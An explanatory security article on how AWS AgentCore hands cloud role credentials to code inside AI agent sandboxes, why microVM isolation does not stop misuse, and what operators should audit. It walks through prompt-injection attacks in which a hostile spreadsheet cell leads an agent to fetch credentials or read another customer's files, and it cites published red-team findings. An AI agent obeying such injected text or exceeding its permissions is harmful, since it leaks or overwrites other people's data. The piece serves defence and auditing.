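# Credential exposure inside AI agent sandboxes: metadata endpoints and the limits of tenant isolation

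## Roles, temporary credentials and agent sandboxes

Amazon Bedrock AgentCore is an Amazon Web Services (AWS) service on which companies run AI agents. Agents on the service run code in a sandbox, a small virtual machine (VM) that keeps the code away from other AWS customers' machines. A customer can give an agent an execution role, a cloud identity whose credentials let the agent call other AWS services. If it does, AWS's *Understanding Credentials Management in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore* states that "any code or actor running inside the VM can access these credentials". The code only has to send a request to the metadata endpoint, a local network address from which a machine reads information about itself and its role's credentials.

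This is how the service normally works, and AWS's *Security best practices for AgentCore Runtime* repeats the warning. The warning applies in every network mode to Runtime, which hosts the agent, Code Interpreter, which runs programs the agent writes, and Browser, which gives the agent a web browser. BeyondTrust's *AWS AgentCore Privilege Escalation*, research by a vendor of access-management software, adds Harness, a managed agent program that AWS builds on Runtime. Code in any of these can use the agent's permissions to act on the customer's cloud account without leaving its sandbox. The damage it can do depends on who wrote the code and what the role allows.

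### Agents that write and run their own code

A language model by itself only produces text. An agent is a program that connects a model to tools, passes the model's requests to them and returns the results, often many times in one job. One common tool runs code. Models are unreliable at adding up long columns of numbers, but to find which region's sales fell last year, a model can write a short program that opens the spreadsheet and adds the column correctly. It might then write a second program to draw a chart. The tool runs each program, usually without a person reading it first, and returns the output to the model.

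In a hypothetical example, a company sells spreadsheet analysis to 400 business customers and uses an agent on AgentCore to do the work. The company keeps all the customers' files in one bucket, a named container in S3, Amazon's file storage service. Each customer has 1,000 files, for a total of 400,000. Each analysis runs in its own virtual machine.

The company should treat the agent's programs as untrusted, even though its own agent wrote them, because the agent can make mistakes and is exposed to prompt injection. A model that misreads a request might overwrite the customer's original file or build a file name from the wrong customer number. Prompt injection is text in an agent's input that makes it follow an attacker's instructions, and a spreadsheet cell can hold such text. The model reads the user's question and the contents of the cells together, and it can't reliably tell which parts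 it should obey. An attacker who can get a file to the agent therefore doesn't need an account with the company.

AWS says one reason to keep the role's permissions small is that language models can "generate arbitrary code." Under the division of duties AWS publishes for Runtime, Amazon is responsible for securing the infrastructure and isolating the virtual machines, while the customer is responsible for the agent's code, the permissions and preventing prompt injection. "An agent should pick its plan, but definitely not its permissions," Neha Rungta, director of applied science at AWS Identity, said at the company's conference on November 30, 2026 (Albertson, 2026, *Agents at the center*).

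### What the microVM separates

A virtual machine is a computer simulated in software, with its own operating system. A microVM is a small virtual machine that starts quickly enough for a provider to create one for a single job and delete it afterwards. It still has its own kernel, the core of the operating system that controls memory, files and processes. AgentCore uses Firecracker, Amazon's open-source software for running microVMs.

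According to AWS, each user session on Runtime gets a dedicated microVM with its own processor allocation, memory and file system. When the session ends, AWS terminates the microVM and clears its memory. This gives the spreadsheet company valuable protection, because a program working on one customer's file cannot read the memory of a microVM running another customer's analysis or leave anything on the local disk for the next session.

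AWS also lets customers run AgentCore agents on instances of EC2, its service for renting ordinary virtual machines, but this mode lacks that separation. Several agents can share one instance, and any code on it can read the credentials of every agent there. AWS therefore requires that all agents on a shared instance trust one another.

Even a private microVM isolates only what is inside it. The bucket with the 400,000 files is in S3, and every session reaches it over the network, so the isolation between microVMs does not restrict access to it. S3 allows or denies each request for a file based on the role used to make it.

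### Roles and policies

A role is an identity in a cloud account with a set of permissions. Unlike a user account, it does not belong to one person. Anyone who needs it and has permission to take it on can "assume" it temporarily. AWS's *IAM roles* (IAM is Identity and Access Management, the AWS permission system) have no passwords or long-term keys.

A role's policy lists the actions the role may perform and the resources it may perform them on. AWS gives a sample policy for AgentCore, which it describes as "properly scoped permissions". The sample allows the role to read and write any object in one named bucket.

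If the spreadsheet company copies this sample and fills in the name of its bucket, every session will be able to read and overwrite all 400,000 files, whichever customer it is for. That access would be reasonable for an agent that serves a single user, but an analysis here has legitimate use for at most 1,000 of the files. The other 399,000 belong to the other 399 customers. The sample does not grant permission to list the bucket's contents, so a hostile program would have to know or guess the names of the files it wanted. That is a weak obstacle if the names follow a pattern, such as a customer number and a month.

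The same AWS page advises that an execution role should have no more privileges than the users who can invoke the agent. AWS may mean only identities inside the customer's own cloud account, in which case the company complies, because its own server makes the call. But if the advice also covers the people who upload the spreadsheets, the sample policy violates it, because the role can reach the data of all 400 of the company's customers instead of just one. AWS treats the spreadsheet company as its tenant and cannot tell that company's customers apart unless the company builds a way to do so.

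### Temporary credentials

Because a role has no key of its own, a program that assumes it receives temporary credentials, which let their holder act as the role until they expire. They have three parts, which AWS describes in its command-line reference. The access key ID identifies the set of credentials. The secret access key signs requests. The session token must go along with each request, and marks the credentials as temporary ones. An expiry time comes with the set. (Version 2 of the metadata service uses a token too, but that one guards the endpoint and is no part of the credentials.)

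To fetch a file, a program signs a request with the secret key. It sends the request, the signature, the key ID and the session token, but not the secret key. AWS checks the signature, identifies the role the credentials represent and checks the policy. An eavesdropper who intercepts a request therefore still lacks the secret key needed to sign others. But anyone who copies the key ID, secret key and session token can sign requests just as the original program did.

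Temporary credentials are bearer credentials, which means they work for whoever holds them. By default, nothing ties them to the machine that first received them. Datadog's *Stealing EC2 instance credentials through the Instance Metadata Service* points out that credentials stolen from an EC2 instance can be used outside it. They also work in every AWS region, whichever region issued them. In the invented company, a program inside a microVM could send the three strings to a computer anywhere in the world, and that computer could read the bucket even after the microVM was gone.

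Someone who steals a role's temporary credentials can do only what the role allows, and only until the credentials expire. According to AWS's *Temporary security credentials in IAM*, the credentials can last from a few minutes to several hours. A few hours is enough time for a program to copy many files.

### Why the metadata endpoint exists

When a machine gives credentials to any program that requests them, customers don't have to put long-lived keys on it themselves. Before 2012, they had to do this for any program on an EC2 instance that needed another AWS service. Samuelsson's *IAM roles for EC2 instances*, the post that introduced the new method, describes the difficulty of delivering keys safely to a large and changing fleet of machines and of replacing them regularly. Its "before" example is a few lines of code with the key ID and the secret typed into them. Anyone with a copy of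 such code also has the key, which works until somebody replaces it.

AWS announced roles for EC2 instances on 11 June 2012 (AWS, 2012). Customers could attach a role to a machine when launching it. The metadata service, which already provided software on the machine with information about its network and storage, then supplied temporary credentials for the role. AWS replaced these credentials several times a day and made each new set available before the old one expired. The "after" example in Samuelsson's post contains no key.

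Sumo Logic's *Pragmatic AWS Principle of Least Privilege with IAM*, a guide from a log-analysis company, pointed out the weakness almost at once. In an update dated 12 June 2012, the company praised the design's convenience but warned of an "Achilles heel", which was that any user with access to the instance could get valid credentials with one simple web request. Only software on the machine can reach the endpoint, which keeps outsiders away, but the endpoint does not distinguish between programs on the machine. That was tolerable in 2012, when a server's operator had normally chosen all the software on it. An agent sandbox uses the same arrangement, but its operator can't be assumed to have chosen all the software that runs in it.

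### The Capital One breach

The 2019 Capital One breach made metadata endpoints a well-known target, and it involved software that the operator had chosen to run. Capital One, an American bank, ran servers on AWS behind a web application firewall, which inspects incoming web traffic. According to Krebs on Security's *What We Can Learn from the Capital One Hack* (2019), which relied on a source with direct knowledge of the investigation, a mistake in the firewall's configuration let an intruder make it relay requests to the metadata service, which outsiders could not reach directly. Tricking a program into sending a web request to an address the attacker chose is called server-side request forgery (SSRF). The metadata service returned the credentials of the firewall's role. That role had far more access than a traffic filter needs, since it could list and read all the files in any of the bank's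 storage buckets.

The intruder was Paige Thompson, a former AWS engineer. The U.S. Department of Justice's indictment, *United States v. Paige A. Thompson* (2021), describes how Thompson used the credentials to list the buckets and then copy their contents to a server at home in Seattle. Prosecutors treated every copy command as an implicit false statement that an authorized user had sent it. That is close to a legal definition of the bearer problem, because the stolen credentials made Thompson's commands look like the bank's own.

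The data covered more than 100 million people in the United States, and Thompson took data from more than 30 organisations altogether. A jury convicted Thompson of wire fraud and computer intrusion in June 2022. By then, Capital One had been fined $80 million and had settled customers' lawsuits for $190 million, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Former Seattle tech worker convicted of wire fraud and computer intrusions*.

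The dispute over who was to blame still matters because it also arises with agents. Amazon told Krebs on Security that the firewall's configuration had caused the intrusion and that the metadata service had played no part. Stephen Schmidt, then chief security officer of AWS, was slightly less categorical in a letter to Senator Ron Wyden. He accepted that the attacker had probably used SSRF, but called it "not the primary factor" and one of several ways someone already past the firewall could have reached the data, as CRN's *Senators Urge FTC Probe On ‘Defective’ AWS Cloud Services* reports. Wyden and Senator Elizabeth Warren responded by asking the Federal Trade Commission to investigate. They noted that Google and Microsoft had built in protections against SSRF in 2013 and 2017 respectively. In the letter summarised in the Office of Senator Ron Wyden's *Wyden and Warren to FTC*, they argued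 that Amazon "knew, or should have known" of the weakness and so bore some of the responsibility.

Both sides are partly right. The theft, as carried out, needed all three of a faulty firewall, a metadata endpoint that answered a relayed request, and a role with too many permissions. Amazon controlled the endpoint, and Capital One controlled the firewall and the role. Schmidt may be right that the attacker had other routes, but that is no reason to leave this one open. Amazon narrowed it on 19 November 2019 by adding an optional protection for metadata requests and a way to turn the metadata service off (AWS, *Announcing Updates to Amazon EC2 Instance Metadata Service*, 2019). Nobody in the dispute defended the role, and Schmidt wrote that its permissions were "likely broader than intended". Those permissions let the attacker use one stolen set of credentials to obtain the records of 100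 million people.

An agent sandbox removes the hardest part of that attack. Thompson had to find a server whose firewall would forward a request, but a program inside a microVM can make the request itself, and the sandbox exists to run programs that a model has just written. *AgentCorruption* (Cornelißen, 2026) describes a demonstration by the security firm Zenity Labs in which a single chat message to a publicly reachable AgentCore agent was enough to obtain its credentials. AWS does not regard this result as a vulnerability.

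## How the credentials reach code inside the microVM

A program in one of the spreadsheet company's microVMs can fetch a file from S3 even though nobody has typed a key into it. AgentCore assumes the company's role, puts the temporary credentials in a small data store beside the microVM and replaces them before they expire. The program's AWS library reads the credentials from the metadata endpoint and uses them to sign the request for the file.

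### Assuming the role

Besides its permissions policy, every role has a trust policy, which lists who may assume it. To use a role with AgentCore, a customer names the AgentCore service in the role's trust policy. AWS's *Security and access controls*, the security guide for Harness, gives a version with no further conditions. For Runtime, AWS recommends also requiring that the request come from the customer's own account and concern an AgentCore resource that the customer has specified. These conditions guard against the "confused deputy" problem, in which an outsider gets a trusted service to use its authority on the outsider's behalf.

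According to BeyondTrust, AgentCore then assumes the role and delivers temporary credentials to the microVM, much as EC2 does for its instances. AWS checks the trust policy when the service assumes the role, so the policy does not control which program inside the microVM later reads the credentials.

### A data store outside the guest

The physical server that runs a microVM is the host, and the system inside the microVM is the guest. Each microVM has its own Firecracker process on the host. Firecracker's *microVM Metadata Service* describes the service (MMDS) as having three parts. Software on the host writes data through an interface, a data store holds the data for that one microVM, and a very small network program answers the guest's requests. All three parts are in the Firecracker process, outside the boundary that confines the guest. Code in the guest can't change the stored data or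 read the store's memory directly, but it can send a request and read the reply.

The guest sends its network traffic through a virtual network card, and Firecracker examines each outgoing packet. It answers packets sent to the metadata address and passes the rest to the host's network. The default metadata address, 169.254.169.254, is link-local, which means that routers don't forward packets sent to it. Because Firecracker answers requests for credentials itself, they never reach the network outside the microVM, and a firewall there can't block them.

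The store holds whatever the host puts in it. Most of Firecracker's examples are harmless facts such as host names, but one is a secret key that has to change regularly. A program on the host writes the key into the store, and the guest requests it. When the program later replaces the key, the guest's next request returns the new one. A request made during the update returns either the old key or the new one, never a mixture.

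By default, the guest can't reach the metadata service. Whoever sets up the microVM has to allow metadata requests on one of its network interfaces and then put data in the service's store. A platform built on Firecracker could leave the service off, or use it only for host names. AWS chose to turn it on and supply the credentials of any role the customer attaches.

AWS built a route for credentials to enter the microVM, so code that reads them hasn't escaped, and a test that looks only for escapes won't detect this access. AWS chose to provide the route because an agent needs some way to prove its identity when it calls a model or opens a file in S3. But the microVM would isolate customers just as well without the route.

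### How a program finds the credentials

Most programs access AWS through one of its software libraries. When a program requests a file, for example, the library looks for credentials in a series of places and stops when it finds valid ones. AWS calls this series the credential provider chain. It usually includes keys in the program's settings, identity tokens, an endpoint for containers and the metadata service, but it varies by programming language.

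The credentials an agent uses can therefore differ from the ones its sandbox exposes. Suppose a developer at the spreadsheet company puts an access key in the agent's settings. The library may find that key first and never contact the metadata endpoint, but any other program in the microVM can still request the role's credentials from it. A developer who sees only the access key in the agent's own requests might conclude that the role doesn't matter.

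The libraries also try to renew credentials automatically when they expire, so a long analysis can continue without interruption. On EC2, new credentials are available at least five minutes before the old ones expire, according to AWS's *Retrieve security credentials from instance metadata*. Injected code can also fetch new credentials for as long as it runs in the session. Expiry therefore does little to stop that code, though it does disable credentials that someone has copied elsewhere.

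### Why injected code gets the same answer

Suppose a user asks the spreadsheet agent for total sales by region. The model writes a program that uses the AWS library to open the file, and the library requests the role's credentials from the endpoint. In another session, a cell in the spreadsheet contains an attacker's instructions, and the model writes a program that requests the credentials to send them to the attacker. The endpoint can receive identical requests in both sessions, from the same kind of microVM.

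Firecracker can judge a request only by its packets. The guest's kernel tracks which program sent each packet, but the packet doesn't carry that information. Identifying the program wouldn't help much anyway, because the code that adds up the sales and the code that steals the credentials can be in the same program, running under the same user account. They differ in what they do with the credentials, which happens after the endpoint has sent its reply.

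BeyondTrust's tests on Runtime show that the endpoint makes few checks on who is requesting credentials. The customer's agent runs there under a limited user account. AWS also offers a function that lets authorised callers run commands in the same microVM, and those commands run as root, the account with full control of the guest. BeyondTrust used this function to read the role's credentials without involving the agent or its model. AWS advises customers to run their containers as a non-root user, which limits what hostile code can change inside the microVM. But an ordinary user account can still send a web request to the endpoint unless something in the guest blocks it. Version 2 of the metadata service adds a metadata session token, but code in the microVM can request one just as the library does.

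Credentials can leak without a hostile program. AWS warns EC2 customers that web proxies, page validators and some XML processors can expose credentials when they make web requests for other people, as Capital One's firewall did.

### Which AgentCore components have a role

AgentCore's four components deliver credentials by the same method, but a customer can create only two of them without a role.

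| Component | What runs in the microVM | Execution role |
|---|---|---|
| Runtime | The customer's own agent program | Required |
| Harness | An agent program that AWS manages | Required |
| Code Interpreter | Programs and commands submitted to it, often written by a model | Optional |
| Browser | A web browser that an agent controls | Optional |

AWS's *CreateAgentRuntime* and *CreateHarness*, the reference pages for setting up agent runtimes and harnesses, list the role as required. A harness needs permissions for the services its agent calls, including the one that runs the language model. AWS's *CreateBrowser* marks the role as optional, and its *create_code_interpreter* requires a name and a network setting but no role. According to BeyondTrust, a Code Interpreter or Browser without a role has no credentials to expose.

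An agent often uses several of these components. The spreadsheet company could run its agent on Runtime and send the programs the model writes to a Code Interpreter. The agent and the programs would run in separate microVMs with separate role settings, so the programs couldn't read the agent's credentials from their own endpoint. If the agent instead ran each program in its own microVM on Runtime, alongside the agent itself, to save time or money, every program could read the credentials for the agent's role. A person using the service would see no difference between the two designs.

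AWS's examples make it easy to attach a role without considering whether the job needs one. The web console instructions in AWS's *Creating an AgentCore Code Interpreter* include a step for specifying a role, and all three code samples attach one. A developer who copies a sample gets a sandbox with credentials, even if its only job is to add up columns in a file the agent has supplied. AWS also provides a ready-made Code Interpreter, which it describes as having "the most restrictive options". Customers who create a custom one choose its network setting and role. AWS's Browser sample attaches a role called "Sessionreplay" and turns on recording to an S3 bucket. The name suggests the role is for saving the recordings, but other code in the microVM can use it too.

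#### The network mode makes no difference to delivery

The network modes for a custom Code Interpreter include "Sandbox", which limits access to the outside network, and "Public", which allows access to the internet. AWS says that code receives credentials whatever the network mode, though a customer might reasonably assume that code in Sandbox mode has none or can't reach them. This fits Firecracker's design, in which the request for credentials never reaches the network.

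Sonrai Security, a cloud security company, confirmed this in *Sandboxed to Compromised* from inside a Code Interpreter in Sandbox mode. Code there could still read files through S3's normal interface, so it must have had its role's credentials. It couldn't reach the AWS service that issues temporary credentials. Sonrai realised that even when the sandbox's network blocks the service a permission is for, the permission can still work for someone who copies the credentials out.

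Suppose the spreadsheet company's role can read both the S3 bucket and a billing database on another AWS service. In Sandbox mode, the code might reach only the bucket. A reviewer who tested from inside would conclude that the database was safe, although someone could use the credentials in the microVM to read it from elsewhere. The role's list of permissions is therefore a better guide to what is exposed than a test of what the code can reach.

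#### Agents on EC2 instances

AgentCore's EC2 mode uses more roles. AWS's *Security model and permissions for Runtime Instances* lists an execution role for each agent, a role attached to the instance for collecting system logs, and a role that AgentCore uses to launch and manage the machines. AgentCore periodically refreshes the agents' credentials. Customers can run an agent in a privileged mode, which on Linux means as root, but AWS does not let a privileged agent share an instance with other agents.

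### Other ways to deliver credentials

A sandbox can also receive credentials through environment variables, an older and simpler method than metadata endpoints. These are named pieces of text that a program receives when it starts. Runtime and Harness each accept up to 50 variables of up to 5,000 characters each, which leaves plenty of room for keys. By default, a program passes its variables on to any program it starts, so code that an agent runs is likely to inherit the agent's keys.

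Credentials in environment variables also can't normally be renewed while a program is running, because software outside the program can't change its variables. This encourages people to use long-lived keys, which don't expire if stolen. AWS also includes the variables in its response when a customer creates a harness, so a key stored there could end up outside the sandbox, in the records of whatever tool made the request.

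Another common case is the container, which packages a program with the files it needs and normally shares the machine's kernel with other containers. AWS's *Container credential provider* covers Amazon's two container services, ECS and EKS, where the library fetches credentials from a web address specified for each container. A machine that runs 20 containers can therefore give each a different role, which a single endpoint for the whole machine can't easily do. But every program inside a container can still read that container's address and send the request.

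EKS runs Kubernetes, which manages containers in groups called pods. Kubernetes can place a signed identity token in a file inside the pod, and the AWS library exchanges the token for a role's temporary credentials. Any code that can read the file can make the same exchange. Kubernetes also gives each pod a token for the cluster's control system unless the operator turns this off. A pod with no cloud role may therefore still contain a working credential, although what that credential can do depends on the cluster's permissions.

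InfoQ's *AWS Nitro Sandboxes Put Each EKS Pod in its Own MicroVM* (2026) reports that in November 2026 AWS launched Nitro Sandboxes, which can put an EKS pod or an ECS task in its own Firecracker microVM. Customers turn this on for a pod with a single setting. A separate kernel gives the pod much stronger protection from its neighbours. But the pod's code still needs credentials to call AWS, so the operator has to check which identity the pod has.

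Nitro Sandboxes also have a confidential mode that releases keys only after attestation, a check on the software a machine is running. Attestation can keep a key away from the wrong machine, but it usually covers only the software present at startup, and a model may write its program long after that.

#### Google Cloud and Azure

On Google Cloud, the counterpart of a role is a service account, and programs get access tokens for it from a metadata server. Google Cloud has a detection rule for AI agents on its platform that try to fetch these tokens, so the basic arrangement resembles Amazon's. Google rates the alerts as low severity by default and advises customers to look for other alerts on the same agent at about the same time, since those may indicate an attack rather than a failure to follow best practices. This caution is sensible because Google's own software libraries routinely fetch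 tokens from the metadata server. Like the endpoint, a monitoring system that records only the fetch has little basis for distinguishing an attack from normal use.

Ordinary virtual machines on Microsoft Azure get tokens for their managed identities from a metadata service, also at 169.254.169.254. Some of Azure's hosted services use a different local endpoint and put its address in an environment variable. An agent sandbox built on one of these services may or may not pass the identity on to the code inside, so the operator has to check the product's settings.

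### A checklist for finding out what a sandbox exposes

An operator can find out most of what code in a sandbox could read from the configuration and documentation, without running anything.

1. List every sandbox the agent uses. The agent, its code tool and its browser may each have a microVM and a role. For Runtime, note whether the agents run in microVMs or on EC2 instances, where they can read one another's credentials.
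2. Find the role for each sandbox. AgentCore's configuration calls it `roleArn` for Runtime and `executionRoleArn` for the other three. For a harness, the request in AWS's *get_harness* returns it. If the field is empty for a Code Interpreter or Browser, there are no role credentials to read.
3. Read the role's permissions policy in full, and count permissions that the network mode makes unusable from inside. Look especially for permission to read stored secrets or assume other roles, because either can lead to more credentials.
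4. Read the trust policy to see which services and accounts can assume the role. A role that other systems share often has permissions that the agent doesn't need.
5. Check which version of the metadata service the sandbox accepts. AWS's *RuntimeMetadataConfiguration* describes a setting that restricts Runtime to version 2. The setting affects how code must ask for credentials, and says nothing about whether there are any.
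6. Read the environment variables and look for keys, passwords and tokens, including ones for services outside the cloud provider.
7. Look through the files that come with the sandbox. Developers sometimes leave credentials in a container image, and Runtime can also attach up to five file systems. In Kubernetes, check for identity tokens as well.
8. List the other local services that the code can reach. Each Runtime microVM has a platform server that manages the session and can provide shell access. AWS says it can't affect other sessions, but advises customers not to give agents unrestricted access to local addresses.
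9. For another provider's sandbox, find out whether the code can reach a metadata server, which identity the provider attaches by default and whether the customer can remove it. If the documentation doesn't say, assume that the code can use the attached identity until the provider confirms otherwise.

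## What tenant isolation protects and what it leaves open

A microVM keeps other AWS customers from reaching the credentials inside it. It gives much less protection against the spreadsheet company's own users, staff and other agents, and none against hostile code already inside the microVM.

### What AWS promises

AWS gives each user session on Runtime its own microVM, with separate processor, memory and files, and destroys the microVM when the session ends. AWS says that code in the microVM can't reach other customers' workloads or escape from the virtual machine. It makes a similar claim about Code Interpreter.

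Sonrai Security, BeyondTrust and Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, have all published attacks on AgentCore, none of which broke out of a microVM. BeyondTrust (2026) praised AWS for using full virtual machines and said that other companies selling agents as a service offer weaker isolation.

A session can outlast its microVM. According to AWS's *Use isolated sessions for agents*, AWS by default stops a Runtime microVM after 15 minutes without activity, or after eight hours in total. The session remains valid, and the next request to it starts a new microVM. Anything in memory or on the ordinary local disk is lost, but customers can turn on session storage, which preserves the files in one directory. A hostile program could leave a file there for the same session to read the next day. AgentCore also records file permissions in persistent storage but doesn't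 enforce them, so marking a file as private doesn't protect it from other code in the session.

It is less clear when Code Interpreter deletes session data. AWS's *Session management*, a page from the service's preview period, says that AWS cleans up a session's data when the session terminates, but it also lists a 30-day retention policy for session data without explaining which data that means. The spreadsheet company should ask AWS about this if it promises its own customers prompt deletion.

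### Matching users to sessions

AWS keeps sessions apart, but the customer has to make sure each user ends up in the right one. The spreadsheet company's server calls AgentCore on behalf of all its users and sends a session ID with each request. AgentCore routes requests with the same ID to the same microVM. AWS says it checks the format of the ID but not whether the ID belongs to the caller. It also couldn't check which user is behind a request, because every request comes from the company's server.

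Suppose the company's website stores the session ID in the user's browser, and the server passes on whatever ID the browser sends. Someone at customer B logs in normally, then replaces their session ID with one that belongs to customer A. They can now ask the agent about A's spreadsheet and A's earlier questions. The microVM still isolates A's session from other sessions, but the server has let B's user into it.

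AWS asks for session IDs of at least 33 characters, but a long ID can still be easy to guess. Its sample code builds one from a user number and a conversation number, and a comment in the code mentions a random ID as an alternative. Random IDs help, but AWS mainly advises having the server keep its own record of which sessions belong to which user and never accept an ID from the browser.

Runtime can also receive a user ID, which an agent uses to obtain tokens for outside services on that user's behalf. If the company's server sends this ID as plain text, AWS doesn't verify it, so a server that copies it from the browser lets one user impersonate another. For production, AWS prefers a signed token that it can verify, issued by the company's login system.

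For customers with high security needs, AWS recommends giving each user or group of users a separate cloud identity for calling the agent, which it calls "the strongest control". This may be weaker than it sounds, because AgentCore checks whether an identity may invoke the runtime as a whole, not whether it may enter a particular session. If the identities for A and B can both invoke the same runtime, that check alone won't stop one from supplying the other's session ID. To get the full benefit, the company would probably have to give each customer a separate runtime as well. AWS also advises customers to watch their logs for an identity entering a session that a different identity created. Separate identities would at least make this possible, since with one shared identity AWS's log records the same caller for everybody and can't show that B has entered A's session.

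### Five adversaries

How much the microVM boundary helps depends on who the attacker is and whether they want the machine's memory and files, the role's credentials, or the data the role can reach.

| Does the microVM boundary help against... | Memory and files | The role's credentials | Data the role can reach |
|---|---|---|---|
| another tenant (a different AWS customer)? | Yes | Yes, unless someone copies them out | Partly: it keeps the credentials away, but permissions must protect the data |
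| another user of the same agent? | Yes, if the company matches users to sessions correctly | No: the user's own session has credentials for the same role | No |
| hostile content in the user's own session? | No, though it protects other sessions | No | No |
| a colleague with fewer permissions? | No, if the colleague can run commands in that session | No, if the colleague can run commands in any of the agent's sessions | No, if the colleague can run commands in any of the agent's sessions |
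| another agent in the same account? | Yes, unless the agents share an EC2 instance | Yes, unless they share an instance or one can run code in the other's sandbox | No: it depends on each agent's permissions |

Tenant isolation keeps one tenant from reading another's credentials. An attacker who rents a microVM on the same physical server will find only their own role's credentials at the metadata endpoint. They can still send requests to S3, as anyone can, so the bucket's permissions have to keep them out of the spreadsheet company's files.

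#### A colleague with fewer permissions

Suppose an analyst at the spreadsheet company isn't allowed to open the bucket but is allowed to run commands on the agent's runtime. BeyondTrust showed that such a command can read the role's credentials, which the analyst can then use to open the bucket. The analyst doesn't need anyone else's session ID, because a new ID starts a new microVM with the same role.

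AWS advises giving the role no more privileges than the people who can invoke the agent have, which would prevent this. That advice is hard to follow, though, because many agents are meant to let people get answers from data they can't open directly. AWS has a separate permission for running commands, and the company can withhold it from staff who only need to ask the agent questions. This stops them from running commands directly, but they may still be able to get the agent to run code for them.

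#### Another agent in the same account

Unit 42 found that one agent could do serious harm to other agents without leaving its microVM. It examined the AgentCore starter toolkit, an AWS command-line tool that sets up an agent and can create its role automatically. Unit 42 reports that these automatically created roles had permissions over every agent in the account.

An attacker who compromised one agent could download another agent's container image and find in it the identifier of that agent's stored conversation history. With the identifier, the attacker could read the history or plant false entries in it. The attacker could also use the compromised agent's role to run code in any Code Interpreter in the account, with that interpreter's permissions.

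AWS told Unit 42 that roles of this kind "should never be used in a production system" and added a warning to its documentation. The researchers began with an agent under their control, so their work shows what an attacker could do after compromising an agent, not how easy the compromise would be. Still, a company with several agents has to consider all their roles together, because an otherwise harmless agent can use a powerful agent's permissions if it can run code in that agent's sandbox.

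### Two customers, one role

Two of the spreadsheet company's 400 customers, A and B, have separate sessions and microVMs, and the company's server always uses the correct session ID for each. The company has copied AWS's sample policy, so the agent's role can read and write every object in the bucket.

1. A user at A uploads a spreadsheet. One of its cells contains an attacker's instructions.
2. The agent reads the cell and writes a program that requests B's sales file for June. The attacker has worked out the file's name, which has the same pattern as the names of A's files.
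3. The AWS library in A's microVM gets the role's credentials from A's own metadata endpoint and signs the request.
4. S3 checks the signature, finds that the role may read any object in the bucket and sends the file.
5. The program includes B's figures in the analysis, and the agent returns them to A's user.

The program never touches B's microVM. B may not have one running, since its files stay in S3 even when nobody at B is using the service. The program doesn't have to steal any credentials, because it can use the library as the agent normally does. It doesn't need internet access either, because the agent's answer carries the data out. If the program overwrites B's file instead of reading it, the damage remains after AWS destroys A's microVM.

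The same thing can happen without an attacker. If the model gets the customer number wrong, it can open B's file, and S3 will treat the request the same way.

Some of AWS's claims about session isolation are too broad for this case. AWS says that a dedicated microVM "prevents one user's agent from accessing another user's data", but this holds only for data inside the other user's microVM, not for data in a bucket that both sessions can reach. AWS also says that its isolation model prevents "credential sharing or permission escalation" between sessions. Yet even if A and B receive different temporary credentials, both represent the same role and give access to the same 400,000 files. AWS's preview-era guarantee for Code Interpreter was narrower, covering only data "from another user's session", which arguably excludes B's file in S3.

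AWS acknowledges on its security blog that the execution role's permissions apply to everything the agent does, and that customers can't narrow them for a single request through Runtime's configuration. AWS advises customers to assume that an agent could use every permission it has, whether through a model's mistake, prompt injection or a compromised tool. A company that deploys an agent can narrow the permissions for each of its own customers, but it has to build the mechanism itself.

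### Ambient authority and the confused deputy

Programmers ran into this problem on shared computers long before cloud services existed. In *The Confused Deputy* (1988), Hardy tells a "nearly true story" from Tymshare, a company that sold time on its computers. Customers could run a compiler, a program that turns source code into a form the machine can execute. Tymshare had given the compiler permission to write to any file in its own directory because it kept usage statistics in a file there. Customers could also name a file for the compiler's debugging output.

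Tymshare's billing records were in the same directory as the statistics. A customer who had learned the billing file's name gave that name to the compiler as the destination for debugging information. The customer had no permission to write to that file, but the compiler did, so the operating system let it overwrite the billing records.

Hardy's diagnosis was that the compiler had the customer's authority to write the customer's files and Tymshare's authority to write the statistics, but no way to indicate which authority a given write should use. Miller, Yee and Shapiro (2003), in *Capability Myths Demolished*, call such a program a deputy. It becomes a confused deputy when somebody manipulates it into using its authority inappropriately.

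"Capability Myths Demolished" defines ambient authority as authority that is "exercised, but not selected, by its user", and compares it to a building whose doors have no keys and open automatically for anyone allowed in. A program with ambient authority names the file it wants, and the request succeeds if the program has permission. The request doesn't show on whose behalf the program is acting.

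When a program in an AgentCore microVM makes an AWS request, the library normally finds the role's key and signs the request without the program having to choose a key. To request a file, for example, the program supplies only the names of the bucket and the file. Any code in the microVM, including an attacker's, can therefore use everything the role allows.

When a hostile cell leads the agent to open B's file, the agent is also a confused deputy. It is supposed to work for A, who has no right to B's files, but it makes the request with the company's authority, which covers them. The company's server is another confused deputy if it accepts session IDs from the browser. The server is allowed to enter any session, so a user can reach a session they couldn't enter directly by giving the server its ID, just as Tymshare's customer gave the compiler a file name.

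The analyst can read the role's credentials without confusing the agent or AgentCore, because the analyst has permission to run commands and those commands run with the role's ambient authority. Better defences against prompt injection might make the agent harder to confuse, but they wouldn't affect the analyst, whose command never passes through the model.

Hardy considered having the compiler check file names but rejected the idea, because legitimate requests could also point to that directory and somebody would have to update the check whenever a sensitive file appeared. If the spreadsheet company put such a check in its agent's code, a program that the model writes would also be able to skip it by calling S3 directly.

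Hardy preferred capabilities, which are references that both identify a resource and authorise the holder to use it. Tymshare's customer would have had to supply a capability for the billing file, and wouldn't have had one. AWS uses something similar for its own logs in AgentCore. Unit 42 found that the metadata service provides a pre-signed link that lets the microVM upload log data to one location in an AWS-owned bucket. Any code in the microVM can read the link but can't use it to write anywhere else. The spreadsheet company could likewise give a session access to a single spreadsheet instead of a role that can open the whole bucket.

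### Agents that share an instance

AgentCore can run agents on EC2 instances, with a separate instance for each session. Several agents can share a session, either in containers or as ordinary processes, but AWS says that neither containers nor processes provide a security boundary between the agents.

Suppose the spreadsheet company runs two agents in the same session. One analyses files and can read the bucket, and the other handles complaints and can issue refunds. If a malicious spreadsheet gets the first agent to run its code, that code can take the second agent's credentials and issue refunds, although no one gave the first agent that permission. In effect, each agent on the instance has the permissions of all of them. Separate sessions would keep the two agents' credentials apart. However, they would not protect customers A and B from each other, because both customers' sessions of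 the file-reading agent would still have the same role, even on separate instances.

AWS has published two versions of its security page for this option, and one is more explicit about the risk. In the vaguer version, AWS wrote that code on an instance can read "the credentials available to it", which a reader could easily take to mean only the credentials of the agent that the code belongs to. In the more explicit version, AWS wrote that any code on the instance "can read every agent's execution role credentials", and told customers not to run agents that need different permissions in the same session. This version is probably the newer one, because it also covers the privileged mode, which the other doesn't mention. AWS warns in both versions that agents on an instance must trust one another, so a careful reader of the vaguer one could have worked out the danger.

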